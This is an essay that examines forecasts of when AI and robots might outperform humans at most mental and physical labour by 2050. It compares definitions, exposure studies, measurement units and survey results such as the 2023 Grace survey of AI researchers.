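# When could machines outperform humans at most mental and physical labour? Forecasts to 2050

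## What exactly is being forecast?

Forecasts about machines and human work often predict that machines will outperform people first at most mental labour, such as bookkeeping, programming or legal research, and some years later at most physical labour, such as nursing, plumbing or picking fruit. Such a forecast can be checked if it defines "most", here as more than 80%, and names a date, here 2050. The machines are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning software that does what used to take human thought, and robots, which need both such software and a body.

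Few forecasters dispute that machines will outperform humans at mental labour before physical labour. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but someone has to build every robot. Even in the fastest of the 2030 scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI matches human remote workers while robots still largely trail people at physical tasks. Forecasts of the dates diverge sharply, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, attributes to several unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads, how well it substitutes for workers and what it costs.

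### Tasks and occupations

Mental labour means paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, or by thought and speech, without handling objects. Physical labour means paid work that needs a body to move, handle or tend things or people. Almost every job combines the two. A surgeon reads scans and discusses cases with colleagues as well as operating, and a plumber diagnoses faults and quotes prices as well as making repairs. So it matters whether a forecast is about tasks, which are single pieces of work, or occupations, which are the bundles of tasks that employers pay individual workers to do.

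The counts of tasks and occupations can differ a lot. O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks in each occupation. According to Letters from Prometheus' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence II*, a newsletter essay that draws on 2025 work by Matthew Barnett, 34% of those tasks need no physical presence, but workers can do all of the five most important tasks remotely in only 13% of occupations. Software that could do all remote work perfectly would therefore cover roughly those shares of tasks and occupations.

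Forecasters' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, and the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats the later date as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability, which seems to be a misreading. The survey question was only about whether people *could* build such machines, so most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents think about tasks and occupations rather than a delay in putting machines to work.

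### Able to do it, cheap enough to do it, employed to do it

Capability is what a machine can do in principle, and adoption is how much of the work people actually give it. Between the two, the machine has to become cheap enough to use. Suppose that in 2035 a laboratory shows a robot that makes hotel beds better than any housekeeper, but no hotel wants it because its full cost is $90 an hour. The cost then drops below a housekeeper's wage in Zurich in 2042 and in Manila in 2055, and hotels in each place take another ten years to redesign rooms, settle insurance and replace staff who leave. People who agree on all these facts could still answer "When will robots outperform housekeepers?" with dates from 2035 to 2065, depending on whether they mean capability, cost or adoption, and in which city.

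Sarma and colleagues make the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Computer scientists tend to forecast when such a system will first exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will measurably affect productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to electricity, which produced sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They acknowledge that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its release.

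The slow precedents seem more relevant to physical machines. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, saw a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In the summer of 2026, Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the leading American robotaxi company, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Those 39 years overstate the wait between capability and adoption, because the Munich car could not outdrive a person and a great deal of research was still needed. Brooks also holds that technologies from sailing ships to shipping containers each needed more than 50 years of large-scale use before they reshaped the economy. Adam Dorr, research director of the forecasting firm RethinkX, says a disruption takes 15 to 20 years,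 and cites the replacement of horses by cars. They disagree partly because Dorr is timing the replacement of one product by another, while Brooks is timing the rearrangement of everything around it.

Economists expect much of the economy to remain recognisable even if AI progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them to imagine a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, to which they gave a 14% chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year up to 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The economy would then be a quarter larger in 2050 than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but smaller than one would expect if machines had taken over four fifths of all work.

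As of December 2026, capability is uneven. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, a year earlier, a leading model succeeded half the time at tasks of nearly five hours. Robots do well in orderly settings. The Week's *The robot revolution*, from late 2025, describes a machine that unloads nearly 600 cases an hour from trucks, almost double what people manage. Working in homes and physically caring for people are much harder. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks concludes that no robot has reliably demonstrated even one of the basic jobs of elder care, such as helping a person out of bed, and that no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can find its way around almost any American home. Brooks sells non-humanoid warehouse robots and is dismissive of humanoids,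 but a single convincing demonstration would refute either claim.

### Forecasters who have named dates

In *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Oesterle, an emeritus professor at the University of St. Gallen, forecasts separate dates for mental and physical labour. His timeline, finished in or after October 2025, gives 2040 for "cognitive superintelligence", 2044 for "motor superintelligence" and 2050 for the complete replacement of the human workforce. Superintelligence here means doing all tasks better than the best expert, a far higher bar than doing 80% of the work. He calls the timeline one of many possible scenarios and admits that it contains contradictions.

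Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects a much earlier date. In September 2025, *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over all jobs* (Burleigh, 2025) reported his prediction that AI and humanoid robots would replace 99% of work within five years. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that he expects anything done on a computer to be automated first, with humanoid robots "maybe 5 years behind". It is not quite clear when those five years begin. If AGI arrives in 2027, which he thinks possible, a five-year lag points to 2032, but he then predicts that machines will be able to do all physical labour five years from the time of speaking. He has also said that technology often exists without anyone deploying it, and that people "may have a lot more time with jobs". IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* includes this caveat, but most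 headlines leave it out.

In *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics* (2025), Dorr forecast that by 2045 there would be virtually nothing a human can do that a machine cannot do better, and for a tiny fraction of the cost. The forecast combines capability and price, and his case for fast adoption rests largely on price.

Robin Hanson, an economist, expects machines to reach neither threshold by 2050. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several; in The Blaze he gave 2150 as a likely date for AGI. In 1983, as a graduate student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to exceeding people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research. He now says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. Machines could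 pass the 80% mark for mental labour without reaching AGI, so his AGI date alone does not rule that out by 2050. But he also expects progress to come in many small steps, which makes it hard to see how machines could pass that mark by 2050 and still be a century from AGI.

Oesterle and Yampolskiy both put the physical lag, the time between the mental threshold and the physical one, at about five years. Nothing in the logic of the forecast requires it to be that short. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an illustrative economy in which machines take over a kind of work once the world has enough computing power to do all of it. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that what people find easy, such as grasping a cup, tends to be hard for machines.) The model assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work,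 and that the world's computing power grows by about 22% a year. Mental work then crosses the line after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The lag follows directly from those two assumptions, since

ln(10,000,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 80.6 years,

where 0.2 is the continuous growth rate that corresponds to 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same ten-million-fold increase would take about 23 years. Since the ratio of ten million is a rough assumption and nobody has measured it, the 80 years should not be taken as a prediction. The exercise is still useful, because it shows how far apart the two dates can drift without any change in the basic story.

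None of these forecasters applies an 80% threshold to mental and physical labour separately. The nearest published forecast is by Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and early backer of OpenAI. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, an essay that Fortune (2024) covered that September, he estimates that AI can do "80% of 80% of all jobs", maybe more. His examples range from oncologists to farm workers. He thinks AI might replace white-collar jobs first, and that there could be a billion two-legged robots in 25 years. He adds that some societies will not allow AI to do every job it can.

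Taken literally, 80% of the work in 80% of jobs is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all work, if jobs count equally and the remaining fifth are unaffected. That is below the threshold, and it need not include any occupation that a machine can do entirely. Khosla's figure has since varied. In a July 2025 interview with Fortune (2025), he added a date, saying that within five years AI would be able to do 80% of any economically valuable job. In March 2026, an article in Fortune (2026) reported his warning that technology could soon replace about 80% of jobs, but then quoted him as saying that AI will be capable of doing two-thirds of jobs, which is close to 64%.

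Oesterle's timeline also has an 80% figure, which refers to adoption. In it, machines replace 80% of knowledge workers by 2035, five years before they outperform the best expert at everything. That order is plausible because an employer doesn't need a machine better than the best lawyer to replace an ordinary one.

### Reading a forecast that comes with probabilities

Most of the statements above give a year but not how sure the speaker is. More careful forecasters give several years, each with a probability. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give machines a 10% chance of passing the 80% threshold in mental labour by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2065.

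The median forecast is 2036, meaning she thinks machines are as likely to reach the threshold by the end of that year as after it. She would probably give any single year, including 2036, only a small chance. She gives a one-in-ten chance that it happens in 2029 or earlier, and the same chance that it happens after 2065 or never. The gap between 2036 and 2065 is much longer than the gap between 2029 and 2036, which is typical of such forecasts because a technology can be delayed in many ways but there is a limit to how early it can arrive.

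To estimate her probability for 2050, one has to interpolate between the years she gave. If the 40 percentage points between 2036 and 2065 are spread evenly, the probability by 2050 is about 69%. If more of them fall in the early years, which is more likely, it is higher. A colleague with the same median but a 90% year of 2045 would be more than 90% sure of 2050, so a shared median is weak evidence that two people agree about 2050.

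The word "median" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. The median year in a survey is often the middle one of many people's answers. If half the respondents said 2030 and the other half said 2100, the median would fall between those years and match nobody's answer.

A single forecast of this kind is also hard to prove wrong. If the machines have not arrived by 2040, that doesn't show our forecaster was mistaken, since she gave that outcome a substantial chance. We can judge her only over many forecasts, by checking whether the things she called 90% likely happened about nine times in ten.

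If machines always pass the physical threshold after the mental one, the chance that they pass both by 2050 is the chance that they pass the physical one by then. Someone who is 90% sure that machines will pass the mental threshold by 2050 and 40% sure that they will pass the physical one should put the chance of both at 40%.

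## How would one measure "more than 80% of labour"?

Measuring "more than 80% of labour" requires choosing a unit of labour. Researchers have counted tasks, hours, wages and whole occupations. Tasks are the easiest to count because O*NET already lists them, about 18.5 for the average occupation. But counting tasks gives one that fills every afternoon the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. Counting hours corrects for that. Counting wages also weights each hour by its pay, so an anaesthetist's hour counts for several of a porter's. Occupations are the strictest unit, at least if one counts an occupation only when a machine can do all of it.

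Counting tasks can give a very different result from counting hours. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated how American workers divide their time among nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks. Language models could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take only 16% of the therapist's working time. AI could greatly speed up only 37% of an actuary's tasks, but those tasks, mostly calculation and statistical analysis, take 89% of the actuary's time.

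These time shares are estimates. O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task, but no public dataset records how long each task takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the durations by asking a language model which of two tasks in the same occupation takes longer. They turned the answers into a ranking, then solved for durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day. A task's share of the day is its frequency multiplied by its duration. In 64% of occupations no solution fitted the whole ranking, so they dropped part of it. They also asked workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks. The workers' rankings agreed moderately well with the model's, about as well as individual workers agreed with their colleagues. The 89% for actuaries is therefore rough, but the true figure seems very unlikely to be anywhere near 37%.

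### A worked example

Suppose an economy runs on 100 hours of work, 60 of them mental and 40 physical. Machines outperform people on 90% of the mental hours and 15% of the physical ones. Their share of all labour is

0.90 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 54 + 6 = 60 hours, or 60%.

Suppose 60 of every 100 hours of labour are mental and 40 are physical. Machines could pass the 80% threshold in mental labour and still miss it for labour as a whole because they are far below it in physical labour. Even if they outperformed humans in all 60 mental hours, they would also have to do so in more than 20 of the 40 physical hours. A forecast about "most labour" that combines the two kinds is therefore largely a forecast about robots.

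Now suppose that an hour of mental work pays $40 and an hour of physical work pays $20. The total wage bill is $3,200, and machines outperform humans at work worth $2,280. Weighting by wages therefore raises the machines' share to 71%, although no machine has improved.

The choice between hours and wages may matter less in the real American economy. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey's research institute, estimates that the mental work best suited to automation, such as reasoning and processing information, makes up a little over 40% of working hours and about 40% of wages. One likely reason the two shares are so close is that much of the best-paid mental work, such as managing and negotiating, depends on social skills and falls outside that group.

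### What counts as outperforming

The measure also depends on which people the machine is compared with. According to a summary by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Google DeepMind's proposed scale of AGI levels starts with machines that match unskilled people and ends with machines that outperform 100% of skilled people. For some work, the gap between those levels is very large. For example, a program that produces a clumsy but understandable translation from Finnish outperforms nearly everyone who speaks no Finnish, but it doesn't outperform any professional translator.

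The forecast date can shift by years depending on the quality required, even when the human used for comparison stays the same. MIT Sloan describes research estimating that by 2030 AI could succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time, if the work only has to be minimally sufficient. Near-perfect work would take some years longer. The lower standard is reasonable for an internal memo, but a drug dosage requires the higher one.

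A machine can do better work than a person on average and still be less reliable. A bookkeeper might get 2% of entries slightly wrong, while a program gets only 1% wrong but occasionally sends a large payment to a stranger. Many firms would keep the bookkeeper, even though the program is more accurate. Definitions also differ on cost. Some require the machine to be cheaper than a person, some allow it to be more expensive, and others leave price out.

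One could avoid setting each of these bars separately by asking whether a customer would accept the work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, along with the work a professional had delivered for each. Human evaluators compared an AI's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

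Mazeika and colleagues needed several scores to measure how much work AI can automate. They used the share of projects the AI completes, the dollar value of those projects, and how much the cheapest mix of human and AI work would cut the cost of the whole set. Suppose freelancers charged $100, $100 and $800 for three projects, and an AI can do each of the small ones for $10. The AI has automated 67% of the projects, but they are worth $200, or 20% of the total value. The total bill falls from $1,000 to $820, a saving of 18%. The scores are likely to differ in practice too, because a few large projects account for much of the cost of the real set, where the average project cost $633 and the median cost $200.

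The set also leaves out some remote work, including projects that involve dealing with other people and projects whose results take time to appear. These projects are probably among the harder cases, so succeeding at 80% of the set would not mean succeeding at 80% of remote work.

### Why occupations fall later than tasks

Take an occupation made up of 20 tasks, which is close to the O*NET average. Suppose machines can do any one of them with probability 0.8, and that the tasks are independent of each other. The probability that machines can do all 20 is

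0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

So when machines can do 80% of tasks, they can fully take over only about 1% of occupations. At 90% of tasks, the figure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To take over 80% of occupations, machines would have to do nearly 99% of tasks.

The independence assumption is plainly false, because machines that can do one of an occupation's tasks are more likely to be able to do the others. Software that can calculate an actuary's premiums can probably do the actuary's statistics as well, and a robot that can't carry tiles up a ladder is unlikely to be much good at the rest of a roofer's job. Automatable tasks therefore cluster in the same occupations, and the more they cluster, the more occupations machines can take over whole. In the extreme case, where each occupation is either entirely automatable or not automatable at all, automating 80% of tasks would mean automating 80% of occupations.

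The share of occupations that machines could fully take over lies somewhere between 1% and 80%, and even moderate clustering of automatable tasks within occupations raises it substantially. Suppose machines can do each task with probability 0.98 in 60% of occupations, and with probability 0.53 in the rest. The average is still 0.8, but machines can fully take over about 40% of occupations. The O*NET figures on remote work suggest that real clustering is strong. If the 34% of tasks that need no physical presence were scattered at random, the five most important tasks would all be remote in about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵), compared with the actual 13%.

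Another reason not to read too much into the 1% is that employers can rearrange tasks. If machines do 18 of the 20 tasks in an occupation, and each takes equal time, a firm with ten such workers could in principle give all the remaining work to one of them. Nine of the ten jobs would disappear even though the occupation never became fully automatable. This change would show up in a count of hours but not in a count of fully automatable occupations.

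### Published definitions compared

Measuring machines by the jobs they can do is an old idea. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed it as a standard for human-level AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls this standard the employment test. The definitions behind today's forecasts are more specific and differ on nearly every choice described above.

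Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used two measures in their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for tasks and full automation of labour (FAOL) for occupations. A third measure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists and skilled forecasters. The panel's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do given shares of all the tasks that humans are paid to do.

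| Definition | What it counts | Share required | Human to beat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | All tasks, mental and physical | 100% | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | All occupations | 100% | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people |
| Panel's AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | 90% in every such occupation | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | Up to five times human cost |
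| OpenAI's AGI | Economically valuable work | "Most" | "Humans" | Not stated |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | All distinct tasks that humans are paid to do | 50%, 90% or 99% | Typical human | Not stated |

None of these is an 80% threshold, but the panel's definition comes close to one for mental labour. It is stricter because it requires 90%, sets the bar at a very good professional, and above all requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did all the work of accountants, programmers and translators but only 85% of a diplomat's would fail. The definition is looser on cost, since few employers would pay five times a worker's wage for slightly better work. It also leaves out the mental part of physical occupations, such as a plumber's quotes. Still, a machine that met the definition would almost certainly be able to do more than 80% of mental labour, so the panel's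 date for AGI is probably later than its date for the 80% threshold would be. The institute's footnote describes the event more loosely, as beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

OpenAI's wording is the hardest to test. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and "economically valuable" suggests measuring labour by wages or output, but OpenAI doesn't specify which. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify.

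Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey asked about "unique" tasks, which seems to mean that each task counts once, however many people do it, so driving a lorry would count as much as tuning a harpsichord. In 2018 the median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of such tasks, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Converting these figures into shares of hours would require knowing which tasks respondents had in mind.

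The bundling of tasks into occupations doesn't explain the long gap between the survey dates for HLMI and FAOL. A machine that can do 80% or 90% of tasks may not be able to do the same share of occupations, but one that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and whichever occupation the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that last occupation may well have led people to give a later date.

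### Exposure studies and how people misread them

Many of the percentages in news stories about AI and jobs come from exposure studies. These estimate how much existing work a technology could affect, usually by rating tasks or occupations one at a time. They assess what the technology could do, and often only whether it could help a person do the work.

The most famous figure is 47%, the share of American employment that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne judged in 2013 to be at high risk of computerisation. Three years later, a study for the OECD put the share at 9%. Both counted a job as high-risk if its estimated chance of automation was above 70%, so the difference comes mainly from the unit they rated. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) explains that Frey and Osborne allowed tasks to differ between occupations but not within one, so if they rated bookkeeping as automatable,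 every bookkeeper's job counted as high-risk. The OECD study used a survey of what individual workers do, and many bookkeepers also spend time on tasks such as advising clients. Including those tasks leaves far fewer jobs above 70%. Both figures count whole jobs, so neither measures the share of tasks or hours that could be automated.

Another widely quoted figure, 80%, counts workers whose jobs language models could affect rather than labour that machines could do. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that around 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and around 19% could see at least half affected. Together those figures guarantee only that about 16% of tasks are exposed (0.19 × 50% + 0.61 × 10%). The true share is higher, since both task shares are minimums, but the estimates don't show that it is near 80%. A task also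 counted as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality, so drafting a contract would count if AI let a lawyer do it in one hour instead of two, even though the lawyer would still be doing the drafting.

Rankings of the most exposed occupations also depend on the unit used. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by time, 11 of the top 25 occupations under Eloundou's method dropped off the list. Nine of those were clerical or customer-service jobs, in which AI can speed up many small tasks but people spend much of the day on judgement and conversation. The occupations that replaced the 11 included actuaries, economists and poets.

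The word "affected" poses a similar problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) repeats an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate includes both workers whom AI would replace and workers it would make more productive.

McKinsey's figures are better suited to forecasting the two thresholds, because they count hours and separate mental from physical labour. Yee and colleagues estimate that technology demonstrated by late 2025, including in laboratories, could in theory do the work that fills 57% of US working hours. Software agents account for 44 percentage points of that and robots for 13. Since non-physical work makes up 65% of all hours and physical work 35%, machines could do about 68% of mental labour (44 ÷ 65) and 37% of physical labour (13 ÷ 35). By this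 estimate, both were below the 80% threshold. To reach it for mental labour, machines would have to be able to do about eight more of every 100 hours worked of all kinds.

I would not lean on the exact numbers.

The 57% reflects the more cautious end of expert estimates, and the less cautious end gives 65%. The estimate is also based on whether machines can reach the proficiency a task requires, which is a lower bar than outperforming the people who do it now. AI has improved considerably since, so the 44 points for software are probably out of date. Yee and colleagues say that the estimate is not a forecast of job losses. They put about 40% of jobs in the occupations with the highest potential for automation, but add that people would still have to supervise and check much of that work. Workplace Insight presented this potential as possible job replacement in its headline, *AI and robotics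 could replace as many as 40 percent of US jobs*.

### How much labour is mental?

McKinsey's 65% is one of several estimates. In 2020, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. The remote share is 34% when calculated from O*NET's task list. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites a figure of 60% for the share of workers who could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

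Much of the spread comes from jobs that mix the two kinds of work. A nurse's job is not remote, so none of it is included in the 37%, but the hours a nurse spends on records and handovers count towards McKinsey's 65%. The pandemic figure probably includes people, such as teachers, who could work from home only in an emergency, and less well than in person. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that pupils did significantly worse in American school districts that taught remotely.

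They therefore class classroom teaching, surgery and arguing a case in court as physical, because all three depend on someone being in the room. If mental labour instead means work done by thought and speech without handling objects, most teaching and nearly all courtroom argument is mental. A machine could then pass or fail at teaching the same lesson depending on whether it is required to have a body.

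This uncertainty matters a great deal for a single overall threshold and much less for two separate ones. At the worked example's success rates of 90% for mental and 15% for physical labour, machines outperform people on about 41% of all labour if 34% of it is mental, and on about 64% if 65% is mental. The separate results for mental and physical labour are the same in both cases. With the same machines, the total would be lower still in poorer countries, where more people farm, build and carry.

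### The moving denominator

Work that machines take over stops being paid human labour, so the measured share of labour they have taken over depends on which year's jobs are counted. About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines such as tractors and combine harvesters have therefore taken over a large part of the labour of 1900, but a measure based on today's jobs would barely show this because it leaves out the farm work that people no longer do.

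The same thing would happen in the worked example if employers handed over all 60 hours that machines do better and people found 60 hours of new work that machines can't yet do. Machines would then do 60% of the original 100 hours of labour, but outperform people at none of the 100 hours that people now work. Someone who kept updating the list of human jobs could report a figure near zero for decades, however capable the machines became.

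Yee and colleagues note that in the United States new activities have so far arisen faster than technology has replaced old ones. They give the example of radiologists, whose numbers grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024 while AI was getting better at reading scans. Using a fixed list of occupations doesn't solve the problem, because the work within them changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that the American economy's shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations.

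The split between mental and physical labour can also change. In Kording and Marinescu's economic model, AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment does, so firms automate mental tasks first and workers move into physical ones. If all 60 displaced hours in the example went into physical work, people would do 94 hours of physical work and only 6 of mental work. A share of "current mental labour" would then be a share of those 6 hours, which would consist of the tasks hardest to automate.

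Human performance changes too, since an accountant with an AI assistant is harder to outperform than the same accountant without one. A forecast therefore has to fix a base year for both the work and the workers. The expert panel does this in part by comparing machines with professionals as they performed in 2025. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the tasks people were "currently" paid to do, so the answers refer to work as it was in 2018.

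For a forecast to 2050, the most workable method is probably to count the hours people worked in 2025, separate mental from physical labour, and compare machines with competent workers of that year. This fixed base will become outdated, because by 2050 some of the work of 2025 will have disappeared for reasons unrelated to machines, and some of the work people then care about most will not be included.

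## What dates do surveys and forecasting panels give?

Groups of forecasters disagree about as much as individual forecasters do, and some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. No group has forecast the 80% threshold separately for mental and physical labour, so one has to infer those dates from answers about similar events.

### The survey of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers is the one Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They emailed researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, most were offered $50, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be especially likely to reply. Grace and colleagues also looked for differences between respondents and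 non-respondents, and found none that would change the results much.

Each respondent answered only some of the questions. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, had 1,714 usable answers. The question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, had 774.

An answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. The other half received the years and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, some steeply and some over centuries. Finally they averaged the curves:

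F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent assigns to the event happening within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

That date can be far from the one the middle respondent would give. Suppose four researchers out of ten are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035, and the other six give it a 10% chance by 2060. The average for 2060 is 46%, although most of the group thinks HLMI very unlikely by then. People who expect HLMI never to arrive lower the average. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years.

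They had put almost the same questions to smaller groups in 2016 and 2022.

| Forecast | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2022 | Asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The journal version, which Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the earliest FAOL forecast. Its newest survey answers are still from 2023, so they predate three years of rapid progress.

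Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the FAOL date 48 years closer. Over the same 14 months, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, moved only one year closer on average. Distant dates shift more easily than near ones, but it still seems unlikely that respondents based their general dates on their beliefs about particular tasks. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed researchers' general sense of what was possible more than their view of any one task.

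The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years after the survey, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years after. The survey assigned the two versions at random, so the difference must come from the format. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

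Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Assuming that progress continues at the same speed gives a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast of 24 years and far below the FAOL forecast of 93. Most respondents thought progress in their field had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. But they had worked in their field for a median of only five years, and may not be good judges of how much of the distance remains.

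### Why are HLMI and FAOL almost 70 years apart?

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) were more than 60 years apart in all three rounds of the survey, although a consistent forecaster would give the two similar dates.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) looks larger in years than in probability. The average FAOL curve takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, so a modest drop in confidence delays the 50% date by decades. The 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL are only ten years apart. For 2050, the survey implies a probability slightly above 50% for HLMI. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points for FAOL gives about 17%, though the actual figure is probably somewhat higher because such curves tend to rise faster at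 first. That still leaves a gap of perhaps 30 percentage points, even though the two terms seem to describe the same event.

One possible explanation for the gap, suggested by Grace and colleagues, is that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If so, 2047 would be roughly the date for mental labour and 2116 the date for physical labour, about 70 years later.

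The respondents' other answers count against the idea that they put FAOL in 2116 mainly because of physical work. Before the FAOL question, they each named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56, followed by managers, and then artists and athletes. Construction and repair work was not in the top five. The respondents also expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers well before AI researchers.

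Another possibility is that respondents included adoption in their FAOL dates. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace and colleagues suspected from trial interviews that some people would ignore this for occupations. The mistake is easy to make because "every occupation" brings to mind unions, licences and customers who want to deal with a person more readily than "every task" does. To the extent that respondents made it, the FAOL date is too late as a forecast of capability, and the HLMI date is the better starting point for an 80% threshold.

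The list of occupations before the FAOL question, which ended with one of the hardest to automate, seems a more promising explanation for the gap than the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science. That assumption could explain much of the gap only if a large share of researchers expected a war or some other collapse to stop AI research for generations. But all 774 respondents saw the list before the FAOL question, so the survey can't measure how large the list's effect was.

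Even if the list of occupations caused the gap, FAOL could be the more carefully considered forecast, because thinking of hard cases is a sensible way to judge a claim about all cases. But it would be a poor guide to the 80% threshold, since the occupations that people find hardest to imagine automating can all fall within the excluded 20%. The HLMI date has a milder version of this problem. HLMI requires 100% of tasks, so a researcher who gives it even odds by 2047 should expect machines to pass 80% earlier, but there is no good way to tell from the survey how much earlier.

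### The expert panel's dates for AGI

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three surveys, covers 339 experts who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

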